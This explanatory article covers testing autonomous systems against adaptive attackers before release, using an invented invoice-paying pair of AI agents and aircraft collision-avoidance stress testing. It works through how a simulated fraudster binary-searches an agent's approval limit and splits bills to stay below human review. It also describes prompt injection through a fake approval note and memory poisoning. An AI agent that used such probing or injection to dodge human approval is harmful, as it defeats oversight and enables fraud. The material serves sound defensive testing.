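# Testing Autonomous Decision Systems Against Simulated Adaptive Attackers Before Deployment

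## How a decision system is tested, and what an adaptive attacker adds

An autonomous decision system is software that turns incoming signals into actions without a human deciding each one. The signals may be radar returns, pressure readings, emails or invoices, and the actions may range from steering commands to bank transfers. Developers usually test such a system before release by giving it the inputs it will receive in ordinary use and counting its mistakes. This works well for mistakes that occur by chance, but badly where somebody stands to gain from a mistake, because a fraudster or a hostile state picks inputs for their effect and changes them when they fail. Testers therefore also simulate adaptive attackers, which are people or programs that try something, watch how the system responds and choose the next attempt accordingly.

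Researchers have used simulated attackers, or closely related methods, to test aircraft collision avoidance, self-driving cars, industrial alarms, AI agents that read email, defences of language models, groups of agents that exchange messages, and gates that approve an agent's actions. They have also had to deal with test environments that leak or that the system under test (the decision system together with its safeguards) recognises. The methods vary by field, but the conclusions that a test result supports vary much less, and an example from an accounts department is enough to show this.

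### From signal to action

An AI agent is a language model connected by software to tools, a memory and a control loop, so that it can carry out a task as well as write about it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides the agent's work into eight stages: it perceives the task, retrieves information, reasons, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result, and reflects on its own output before the next round. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and others repeat the middle ones many times. A collision-avoidance computer has a much shorter loop, but an attacker can interfere with either kind of system at the same few points.

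Signal validation is the set of checks that determine whether the system trusts an input such as a sensor reading, a document or a message. Coordination is the exchange of messages by which several agents divide work or agree on what to do. Dividing work lets agents specialise, but Shahriar and colleagues point out that it also opens a new channel between them and makes the whole system's behaviour harder to trace to any one part. A governance threshold is a limit at which the software blocks an action, raises an alarm or hands the decision to a human.

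In this invented example, a company uses two AI agents to process its invoices. The first agent, the checker, reads each invoice and confirms that the supplier is on the approved list, that the bank account matches the one on file and that nobody has billed the same job before. It then messages the second agent, the payer, which transfers the money. Any payment above 5,000 dollars needs human approval. The checker does the signal validation, its message to the payer is the coordination, and the 5,000-dollar limit is the governance threshold.

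Shahriar and colleagues grade autonomy from Level 0, where a system only recommends, to Level 3, where it plans and acts from end to end with little or no human involvement. The invoice system is in practice a Level 3 system for invoices of 5,000 dollars or less, although it looks like Level 2 because a human approves the critical steps. An attacker would therefore want to keep invoices at or below that amount.

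### What a clean run on ordinary invoices is worth

Benign testing runs a system on inputs sampled as they would arise when nobody is attacking. It measures the average error rate on those inputs. For example, the company might pick 1,000 of last year's invoices at random, run them through the two agents and find no errors.

The error rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent invoices without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention, 95% confidence, is to rule out any p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely, so the largest rate still standing solves

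(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 invoices and no errors, the company can say that the error rate is probably no higher than 0.3%. A system that gets one invoice in a thousand wrong would still pass this test with no errors about 37% of the time. If the company handles 100 invoices a day, an error rate of 0.3% would mean a mistake every three or four days.

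The rule holds only if the test invoices are independent of one another and come from the same population as the invoices the system will process later. Someone who writes an invoice to get past the checker breaks the second condition, and more data does not fix this. A clean run on a million old invoices would lower the bound to 0.0003%, but the company would know no more about fraud than it did before.

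### A list of attacks

In fixed-attack testing, testers write a list of attacks in advance and run all of them, without changing the list in response to what the system does. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal.

The company's list has one entry, an invoice for 50,000 dollars from an approved supplier for work the supplier never did. The checker passes the invoice because the paperwork is in order, but the payer holds it because the amount is over the limit. A manager who has never heard of the job then rejects it, so the attack success rate is zero out of one.

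This test is easy to run and worth having. It confirms that the threshold is switched on, and the company can repeat it after every software update. But people can misread the success rate as a probability. Suppose the testers lengthen the list to twenty attacks, of which nineteen are oversized invoices with different wording and one is a bill that a fraudster has split into small pieces. If only the split bill succeeds, the attack success rate is 5%, a figure that depends on how many near-copies of the failed attack the testers included. It isn't any fraudster's chance of success, because one who has found the trick will use it every time and one who hasn't will get nothing.

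*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) suggests that testing autonomous systems might require a shift away from "static, well-defined exploitation requirements". The roadmap, published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, proposes that testers measure how quickly an adversary can develop a new way to exploit a system and compare that with how quickly the defenders can counter it. In the invoice company, a supplier who sends one trial invoice a day needs two working weeks to send ten. If the managers review the pattern of payments only once a quarter, the supplier can develop an exploit faster than they can counter it, however well the system does against known attacks.

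### Ten probes

An adaptive attacker might be a supplier on the approved list that decides to bill for jobs it never did. It knows only that the system has an approval limit somewhere below 10,240 dollars. It can see only whether the system pays an invoice immediately or sends it to a human. In tests before release, the supplier is a program and the bank is simulated, so no real money moves.

The program submits a bill for an amount midway through the range where the limit could lie, then uses the response to rule out half of that range.

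| Probe | Amount billed | What happens | Limit lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | goes to a human | 0 and 5,120 |
| 2 | 2,560 | money arrives | 2,560 and 5,120 |
| 3 | 3,840 | money arrives | 3,840 and 5,120 |
| 4 | 4,480 | money arrives | 4,480 and 5,120 |
| 5 | 4,800 | money arrives | 4,800 and 5,120 |
| 6 | 4,960 | money arrives | 4,960 and 5,120 |
| 7 | 5,040 | goes to a human | 4,960 and 5,040 |
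| 8 | 5,000 | money arrives | 5,000 and 5,040 |
| 9 | 5,020 | goes to a human | 5,000 and 5,020 |
| 10 | 5,010 | goes to a human | 5,000 and 5,010 |

Ten halvings shrink the range from 10,240 dollars to 10, a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The supplier then repeatedly bills for 4,990 dollars, slightly below the limit. Forty such invoices bring in 199,600 dollars, and no human sees any of them.

This is the same system that processed 1,000 ordinary invoices and stopped the 50,000-dollar one, and nothing in it has malfunctioned. The checker confirmed paperwork that was in order, the payer paid what the checker had passed, and the threshold held back every payment above 5,000 dollars. The harm comes from a combination of actions, each of which the system was right to allow. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists this among the properties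 that distinguish attacks on agents from attacks on a bare language model. A test that judges one action at a time will miss this kind of attack.

An adaptive test therefore reports the worst outcome the attacker found within its attack budget, rather than an average. The budget is the number of attempts, the computing power and the knowledge of the system that the testers allow the attacker, and the result means little unless it is stated. With five probes instead of ten, the supplier knows the limit only to within 320 dollars and bills 4,800 dollars at a time, so it loses 4% of what it could have taken. With twenty, it would know the limit to the cent but gain almost nothing. The number of attempts therefore hardly matters in this case after the first few. The damage comes from splitting the bill, and a program that never tried this could make a million attempts and find nothing.

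An attacker's knowledge is harder to count than its attempts, so security researchers commonly sort it into three grades, which Shahriar and colleagues also use. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch outputs, as the supplier does. A gray-box attacker knows part of the design, such as the agent's written instructions. If those mention the 5,000-dollar limit, a supplier who has read them can skip all ten probes. A white-box attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute which wording will change the checker's decision. Attackers of agents also differ in what they can access. Some can write to an agent's memory, control one of its tools or send messages on the channel between agents. Most of the attacks in the 274 papers that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed are black-box, so a developer should not expect much protection from keeping the design secret.

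The company might try to deter probing, for instance by freezing the account of any supplier whose invoice goes to a human. That defeats the program in the table on its first probe. A program that adapts to the new rule starts with an invoice for 1,000 dollars and raises each later one by 1,000. It collects five payments before the sixth invoice freezes the account, which places the limit between 5,000 and 6,000 dollars, close enough to exploit from a second account. It could also stop raising its invoices at 4,000 dollars without finding the limit, giving up about a fifth of its takings.

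### Capping the day's total

A better fix is to limit the total paid, which is what the supplier is after. Suppose the company receives 100 invoices on an ordinary day. Four are above 5,000 dollars and already go to a human. The other 96 are for 500 dollars each, or 48,000 dollars in all. The company sets a daily cap on what the payer may transfer without approval, and once the payer reaches it, every further invoice waits for a human.

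| Daily cap (dollars) | Most a fraudster can take in a day | Approvals on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 4 |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 4 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 80 |

With a cap of 30,000 dollars, the first 60 small invoices go through and the remaining 36 wait, though they are legitimate. The false alarm rate, which is how often a check flags or blocks something legitimate, is therefore 36 out of 96, or 37.5%. The cap of 60,000 dollars delays no legitimate invoices on an ordinary day, but it lets a fraudster steal more. The possible loss is the whole cap because the fraudster may bill first thing in the morning and use it all up, leaving every honest invoice to wait.

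An attack result needs a false alarm rate beside it, because if the attacker's takings were the only measure, the lowest cap would look best, and a payer that never paid anybody would look better still. The approvals can also weaken security, since a manager with 80 invoices to sign may well read each one less carefully than a manager with four.

The cap limits the daily loss but not the total. At 30,000 dollars a day, a patient fraudster could still take 7.5 million over 250 working days if nobody looked at the accounts. A tighter cap of 5,000 dollars per supplier per day would limit the fraudster to one payment a day and barely affect suppliers who send the occasional bill for 500. The fraudster's best move would then be to get more suppliers onto the approved list, which would shift the attack from the threshold to the signal validation. To find out whether a repair has worked, testers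 have to run the attacker again with the repair in place and let it adapt.

### When the attacker finds nothing

Suppose the company installs its cap of 30,000 dollars a day and runs a new attacking program that tries to get more than that past the humans. All 1,000 attempts fail. This result doesn't justify using the rule of three to conclude that attacks succeed at most 0.3% of the time.

This arithmetic does not apply to an adaptive attacker's attempts. They are not independent, because the attacker bases each one on the last, so a thousand attempts may all be variations on one bad idea. They are also not drawn from the population of attacks that the system will face after release, which changes with who attacks, what they know and which defences they have already read about. If the program had sent 1,000 oversized invoices to the original system, which had no cap, it would also have failed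 1,000 times, even though splitting the bill would have worked at any point.

Testers can validly apply the rule by counting whole campaigns. They start the attacking program afresh 300 times, with different random choices each time, and reset the system between campaigns. If no campaign succeeds, then at 95% confidence no more than about 1% of further campaigns would. This result applies only to this program with this budget, not to a more capable attacker. Testers can also check the attacking program itself by removing the cap and seeing whether the program discovers bill splitting. If it misses this deliberate weakness, its failure against the real system is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

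A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that one search did not find any. The worst case found is therefore only a lower limit on the true worst case. The strongest assurance in the invoice company comes from arithmetic. If ordinary program code adds up the day's transfers and stops them at 30,000 dollars, no wording on an invoice can get more paid out. The attacker can still test whether code really enforces that cap. It might try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data that an AI agent reads, such as a false note in small print that a manager has already approved the invoice. If this gets a payment past the cap, the limit depended on the agent's judgement and the code was not enforcing it.

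### How far published tests go

Researchers have paid the least attention to attacks that develop slowly. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security, from January 2021 to April 2026, by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes. Only 9 of 144 classifications (6.3%) were for slow attacks on coordination between agents, on the ecosystem of outside tools and suppliers, or on governance, although Chu considers some of these threats among the most severe. None of the benchmarks in the survey, the standard test sets researchers use to compare systems, covered attacks that build up across sessions through an agent's memory or that lie dormant in a model's training. At the invoice company, for example, the checker might store a remark from a January invoice as a fact ("this supplier's bank details change often") and act on it in March. A test that wipes the agents' memory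 after each invoice could not detect this attack.

Chu did the sorting alone, with no second reader to check it, and the search left out most conference talks by hackers and most of what companies publish about their own products, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The lack of any benchmark for slow attacks is harder to attribute to one person's sorting. Chu also offers a theorem that a control in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The daily cap is such a control, since it cannot tell a false invoice from a true one, but it still limits the loss. A control that detects nothing may therefore still be worth having.

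Shahriar and colleagues found that researchers have heavily tested some points of entry, including the user's request and the replies that tools send back, but have largely neglected the messages between agents. The survey also found that the attack success rate is the only measure that allows comparison across studies. This makes it hard for a buyer to choose between two defences, because one may achieve its low success rate by blocking a lot of legitimate work. Stronger protection also consistently took more time and computation, which the attack success rate doesn't measure either.

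Two legal texts come close to requiring adaptive tests, but neither would apply to the invoice company. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If the countermeasures the department expects change substantially, an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval may need it again. The directive covers only weapons. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that the earlier wording was "ensure", which is stricter than "sufficient confidence". The text may soon change again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous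 weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could let foreign adversaries deliberately cause accidents in hastily fielded systems. In late July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing about what the revision should change, so anyone who relies on the 2023 clause should check that it is still in force. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. It does not specify that the attacker must adapt, and it applies to the model's provider, not to a company that uses the model to pay its bills.

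## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for encounters that end in a near collision

Airliners carry a decision system with the same three parts as the invoice company's pair of agents. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio, exchanges messages with their systems about which aircraft should climb and which should descend, and gives no alert until a collision looks likely enough. The current version, in wide use since the mid-1990s, is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). While the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing TCAS's successor, ACAS X, a team that included NASA, Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the prototypes with a program that searched for encounters ending in a near collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which has the same name, and its findings.

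Both systems give the pilot an instruction, called a resolution advisory, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The advisory sets a vertical speed to hold, such as a climb of 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot still moves the controls but has little discretion, because pilots' procedures put an advisory ahead of instructions from air traffic control, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

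TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies hand-written rules to the result. ACAS X looks up the situation in a large precomputed table that lists a penalty for every possible instruction, and issues the one with the lowest penalty. To compute the table, engineers assumed that the other aircraft accelerates at random, and assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to alerting the pilot, strengthening an instruction or reversing it.

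### What random simulation measured

Testers can evaluate a collision avoidance system by simulating random encounters based on past traffic. Lincoln Laboratory used radar tracks from across the United States to build a statistical model of how aircraft behave near one another. Testers draw a starting position from such a model, use the model to simulate the aircraft's movement second by second, and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results of several such studies.

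| Set of simulated encounters | Number of encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000 with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| Largest set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 |
| Small set with far more dangerous encounters | 100,000 | 411 | 187 |

If every encounter in the largest set counts equally, there were roughly 33,000 near collisions with TCAS and 27,000 with ACAS X, a difference far too large to be due to chance. ACAS X also issued fewer alerts, with 121,267 on a further set of 293,101 encounters, compared with 252,656 for TCAS.

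A search for failures cannot produce figures like these, because it deliberately selects dangerous encounters and so cannot measure how often they arise. Random simulation can, but it needs a very large number of encounters when failures are rare. Katz and colleagues give the example of a near collision with a probability of one in a billion. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion encounters without a near collision to conclude that the rate is probably no higher than that, and they would still have no failure to study.

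### Putting a search in charge of chance

A simulator produces chance events with a pseudorandom number generator, code that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. Lee and colleagues let a search program choose a new seed for every simulated second. Each seed determined how the pilots turned, climbed and changed speed during that second, and nothing else in the simulator varied. Pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. Once a pilot responded, the search controlled only that pilot's turns and airspeed.

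The team modeled the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential decisions. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities of moving to the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Here the adversary makes the decisions, and ACAS X is part of the environment it acts on. The state is everything in the simulator, including the internal memory of each aircraft's ACAS X unit. The adversary's action is to choose the seed, and the simulator then advances by one second.

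The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the search could not read or set the program's memory. The team instead identified each state by the list of seeds that had led to it. To return to a state, the search replayed the list from the beginning.

The aim was to find, among all sequences of chance events x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on that end in a near collision, the one with the largest product

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

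where p(x | s) is the likelihood, according to the statistical model, that pilots in situation s would do x. Three rules for the reward express this aim:

- a run that ends in a near collision earns a fixed bonus, which may be zero;
- a run that ends without one loses points equal to the miss distance, the distance between the aircraft at their closest;
- every step before the end earns the logarithm of its likelihood, which is close to zero for an ordinary movement and strongly negative for a strange one.

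Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the run with the best total is the most likely. Here are three invented runs, with a bonus of zero and distances in feet.

| Run | Sum of the log-likelihoods | Miss distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flying, no near collision | −5 | 600 | −605 |
| Near collision after very strange flying | −40 | none | −40 |
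| Near collision after less strange flying | −25 | none | −25 |

Both near collisions score higher than the miss, no matter how likely the miss was. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend setting the penalty for a run without a failure high enough to guarantee that any failure outscores it. Of the two near collisions, the one that is e^15, or about three million, times likelier scores higher. The miss distance also guides the search before it has found any failure, since a pass at 300 feet scores better than one at 600. The fraudulent supplier had no such guidance, because a payment either arrived or did not.

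To choose the seeds, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Each run begins at the starting position. At every point that it has visited before, the search either draws a new seed or reuses the old one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n).

Q is the average total of the runs that used this seed at this point, N is the number of runs that have reached the point, n is the number of those that then used the seed, and c sets how strongly the search favors seeds it has tried less often. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. At a point that 100 runs have reached, a seed tried once gets a bonus of about 215 points, and a seed tried 25 times gets about 43. When a run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and picks seeds at random until the encounter ends. It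 then uses the run's total to update the average of every seed along the way.

There are so many possible seeds that the search could keep drawing new ones indefinitely without learning anything about any of them. The team therefore limited the number of seeds at a point to about 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. This allows 25 seeds after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000. The output is the list of seeds for the best run, which anyone with the simulator can use to replay that run exactly.

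### Eighteen near collisions from a hundred starts

Lee and colleagues searched for near collisions between two aircraft from 100 starting positions drawn from the Lincoln Laboratory model. With a limit of 2,000 runs per position, they found a near collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft and a limit of 1,000 runs per position, they found one from 25 of 100. They also compared the search with plain random simulation for two aircraft, giving both the same amount of time on the same laptop. The search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none.

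That last result contrasts with the large studies, in which random simulation produced thousands of near collisions. The results probably differ because most of the danger comes from a small share of starting positions, which turn up regularly in 75 million draws but seldom in 100. The large studies also used a later prototype and may have modelled sensors and pilots differently.

The team chose starting positions from which a near collision was likely, and then chose the pilots' movements as well, so the 18% is not a collision rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the other 82 positions are not necessarily safe.

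The recorded runs are more useful than the percentage. In one of them, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb away from another aircraft. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot was then below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot responded too late to avoid a near collision. In other runs, a pilot turned unusually sharply, or flew against the advisory for five seconds before obeying it. Most of the near collisions required several such events at once, which helps explain why random simulation so rarely finds them.

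### Three aircraft, three pairs

The most instructive failure involved coordination. When two equipped aircraft meet, the one with the lower radio address chooses its direction first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The other then picks an instruction compatible with that message. Katz and colleagues note that aircraft could in principle pool all their measurements and compute the best joint manoeuvre, but this takes more communication and computing and works poorly when the measurements are uncertain. TCAS and ACAS X therefore coordinate aircraft in pairs, and both use the same scheme so that old and new units can work together.

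Three aircraft form three pairs, and the aircraft in each pair coordinate which one goes above the other. A simplified example shows what can go wrong.

| | A and B | B and C | A and C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case | A above B | B above C | A above C | A climbs, C descends, B stays level |
| Failure | A above B | B above C | C above A | every aircraft has one message to go up and one to go down |

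In the usual case, only B receives conflicting messages, so it stays level while the others pass above and below it. In the failure case, the three decisions form a loop: one aircraft must pass above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. No order of altitudes satisfies all three. Of the eight possible combinations of decisions for the three pairs, six produce a consistent order and two produce a loop. In practice, loops are much rarer than two in eight because the aircraft usually start at different heights, which favours one order.

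The search found encounters of this kind. All three aircraft received conflicting messages, and ACAS X issued all three the same multi-aircraft advisory, with an identical climb rate. The pilots obeyed, and the aircraft kept closing horizontally while the vertical distance between them stayed the same. In the published example, the near collision came 38 seconds into the encounter.

Each message was correct for the pair of aircraft that exchanged it, just as each payment of 4,990 dollars was within the payer's limit. Tests with only two aircraft could not have exposed this failure, because a loop needs three. When Lee and colleagues showed the case to the developers, they learned that the problem was already known and that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both addressing it. The search still found, without being directed to it, a weakness that experts already considered important, which is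 good evidence that the search works.

The three-aircraft encounters were more artificial than the others. The team placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all flying towards the centre, and drew their speeds and heights uniformly from set ranges. The 25% figure therefore comes from a deliberately difficult arrangement, whereas most real encounters involve only one other aircraft.

### The price of a later alert

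TCAS alerts when the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set limits. ACAS X instead alerts when an instruction has a lower expected penalty in the table than silence, so its threshold depends on how heavily the designers penalised needless alerts. Raising that penalty makes the system wait longer. Waiting makes sense when two aircraft are flying level at almost the same height, because it may soon become clear which will end up higher, or that no instruction is necessary.

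A delayed response uses up more vertical separation when the aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 70 feet per second, similar to a speed in one of the published near collisions, and receives an advisory to level off. It loses 350 feet during the pilot's five-second delay. The simulated pilot then slows the descent at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, which takes nearly 9 seconds and another 300 feet. In all, the aircraft needs about 14 seconds and 650 feet to level off. If another aircraft is climbing towards it at the same speed and levels off in the same way, they lose 1,300 feet of separation.

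In one encounter of this type, an aircraft was turning while it climbed at more than 80 feet per second towards another in level flight. ACAS X advised the climbing pilot to level off, but too late to avoid a near collision. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and kept the aircraft apart. Designers could have made ACAS X alert earlier too, but it would then have issued more alerts in the many encounters that need none. Katz and colleagues warn that needless alerts distract pilots and erode their trust, and a pilot who distrusts the system may respond slowly to a necessary alert. Lee and colleagues accept the tradeoff because such fast encounters are rare. Their reasoning holds up if the speeds arise by chance, but less so if somebody chooses them, much as attackers of industrial plants choose their actions when they know the alarm threshold.

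The developers spent 15 months adjusting ACAS X, alternating between simulation and changes to the logic. A search for failures can show a designer how alerting later makes a particular encounter more dangerous, but only random simulation can show how many alerts the delay avoids.

### Failures in one system but not the other

A new system may be safer on average than the one it replaces and still fail where the old one did not. To look for such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same seeds. The simulated pilots flew identically until the two systems gave different advice. The reward went up when ACAS X had a near collision and down when TCAS did. It also rose as the aircraft using ACAS X passed closer together and as those using TCAS passed farther apart. Developers can use this method, called differential adaptive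 stress testing, to find out what an update has made worse.

The team searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each.

| System under test | System for comparison | Runs with a near collision only in the system under test | Starting positions these came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The last column is the better measure, because several of the ten runs from one starting position may be versions of the same failure. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty. These figures are consistent with the large random studies but add little to the evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

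The encounters show where each system is weak. In one, TCAS issued no alert and the aircraft passed safely, while ACAS X advised both pilots to level off and, after the aircraft had crossed in altitude, strengthened an advisory that was now in the wrong direction. TCAS failures often involved reversed advisories. In one, TCAS issued advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude and then reversed them, but the pilots responded with a delay, so each correction took effect after the situation had changed. The aircraft crossed three times before the near collision. In the same encounter ACAS X, which tracks the other aircraft's altitude better, alerted slightly earlier and did not reverse its advisories. So although ACAS X alerts less often than TCAS, it does not always alert later.

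Near-copies of the same failure distort the count far more in a later application. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, searched for errors in software that computes an airliner's route. The search produced a failure in 4,394 of 5,000 runs. Random simulation produced 5, and routes sampled from the developers' usual database produced none. But once the search finds a failure, it looks for more likely versions of it, and many of the 4,394 came from placing two waypoints at the same spot. The search reached its first failure on run 61 and random simulation on run 128, so by that measure the search was about twice as fast, even though it produced nearly 900 times as many failures in total.

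### Too unlikely to matter?

An engineer might object that these results prove little, because a program given enough freedom can always make two aircraft collide. Lee and colleagues themselves describe all 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed as rare in real operations. Changing a safe system to handle absurd encounters could also make it worse in ordinary ones.

They reply that the search looks for the most likely failure, not just any failure. Their example is an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver can avoid that collision, so knowing it is possible doesn't help the designer of a self-driving car, who needs to know the most likely way for the car to crash. Koren and colleagues add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of every other failure.

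The reply is good as far as ranking goes. The published likelihoods are very small, often below 10^−16, but each is a product of dozens of factors, so its small size alone means nothing. An ordinary encounter with 40 steps and a factor of one half at each would score about 10^−12. The likelihoods are also not true probabilities, so only comparisons between similar encounters make sense. For example, two of the published three-aircraft encounters started from the same kind of circle and lasted about the same time. The coordination failure scored 5.8 × 10^−7, while the other, in which one aircraft was squeezed between two others, scored 1.0 × 10^−16. On this evidence, the developers were right to give the coordination problem priority.

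The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a failure that is only more likely than similar ones. The bound also applies to the probability of each single failure, not to the total probability of failure. A thousand different failures, each with a chance of one in a million, together have a chance of one in a thousand. Estimating the true failure rate from staged failures takes a further step, which researchers have developed for self-driving cars.

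The results also depend on the model of pilot behaviour. Real crews get a traffic alert, which warns that another aircraft is near, before any advisory. This makes them less likely to swerve suddenly towards that aircraft, but the simulator left the effect out and so overstated the likelihood of such swerves. It also assumed that pilots always obey advisories eventually, so a search could never have found the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, which happened after one crew followed air traffic control instead of its TCAS advisory. For new types of aircraft, the likelihoods may be partly guesswork, because engineers have to rely on expert judgement when there is too little data to build a model, as Katz and colleagues note.

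### Chance, not malice

The simulated adversary in these tests adapts to ACAS X, but its reward penalises unlikely events, so it represents bad luck rather than a deliberate attack. A hostile pilot or a hacker with a radio transmitter has no reason to prefer typical manoeuvres. A system that passes adaptive stress testing may therefore be very safe in ordinary traffic but still easy to sabotage. To simulate deliberate attacks, testers would have to drop the likelihood term from the reward or replace it with a measure of the effort and resources an attack requires.

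The ACAS X search did not test signal validation. The simulated sensors had no noise, and no aircraft reported a false position. Yet false signals do occur, even without an attacker. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) cites FAA guidance that both TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X may issue false advisories because of surveillance or tracking errors, and that an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat. Aircraft broadcast their own satellite-based positions, and a collision avoidance unit has to check such a broadcast by querying the other aircraft's transponder before relying on it. This gives some protection against false reports, but the search did not test whether an attacker could get past the check.

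In addition to the simulations, the developers of the airliner version flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft and then spent nine months flying the system around the United States, which showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. In September 2018 RTCA, the body that writes US avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the safety case.

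### Driving and shipping since 2025

Recent work on self-driving cars has begun to include the sensor errors that tests with noiseless sensors leave out. *Adaptive Stress Testing* returns a few likely failures, but *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) aims to find the full range. It uses diffusion models, the kind of generative model best known for making images, to produce sequences of sensor errors that make a car collide at a junction. A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), feeds such sequences to the car's planner during driving so that the planner can allow for them. In simulation, this planner had a significantly lower failure rate and less delay than a standard controller. These methods cover faulty sensor signals, but the faults are still accidental rather than forged by an attacker.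 Realism has also become a goal in its own right. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes a shift in the field from finding any failure to finding varied and meaningful ones.

The most useful recent result for retesting a system after a change comes from shipping. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to steer two ships so that a third, with automatic collision avoidance, would hit one of them. They had no ship-traffic model comparable to the radar model of air traffic, so they kept the ships' behaviour believable by letting the network set at most five waypoints per ship, limiting each bend to 30 degrees and penalising abrupt changes of course. The resulting collisions look plausible, but nobody can estimate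 how likely they are.

The network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. The team then changed the collision avoidance system so that it turned left instead of right, and the same network caused collisions in only 19. After further training against both versions, it caused collisions in 55. A developer who had made that change as a repair and tested it with the old attacker would have concluded that it prevented nearly three-quarters of the collisions, but most of that improvement disappeared once the attacker was retrained. The original training took about five days on 64 processor cores, so a developer might be tempted to skip retraining.

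## Self-driving cars: turning staged crashes into a crash rate

A search for failures, such as the one that tested ACAS X, can show how a self-driving car might crash, but not how often it will. The most direct way to measure the crash rate is to drive the car on real roads and count the crashes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research institute RAND Corporation, calculates how far the car would have to drive. It uses American drivers as the benchmark, with the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

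By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 × 10^−8) without a death to show that its fatality rate is probably no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths do occur, testers have to estimate the rate from the number of deaths, and they need about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. The times in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

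| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', given a perfect record | 275 million (12.5 years) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

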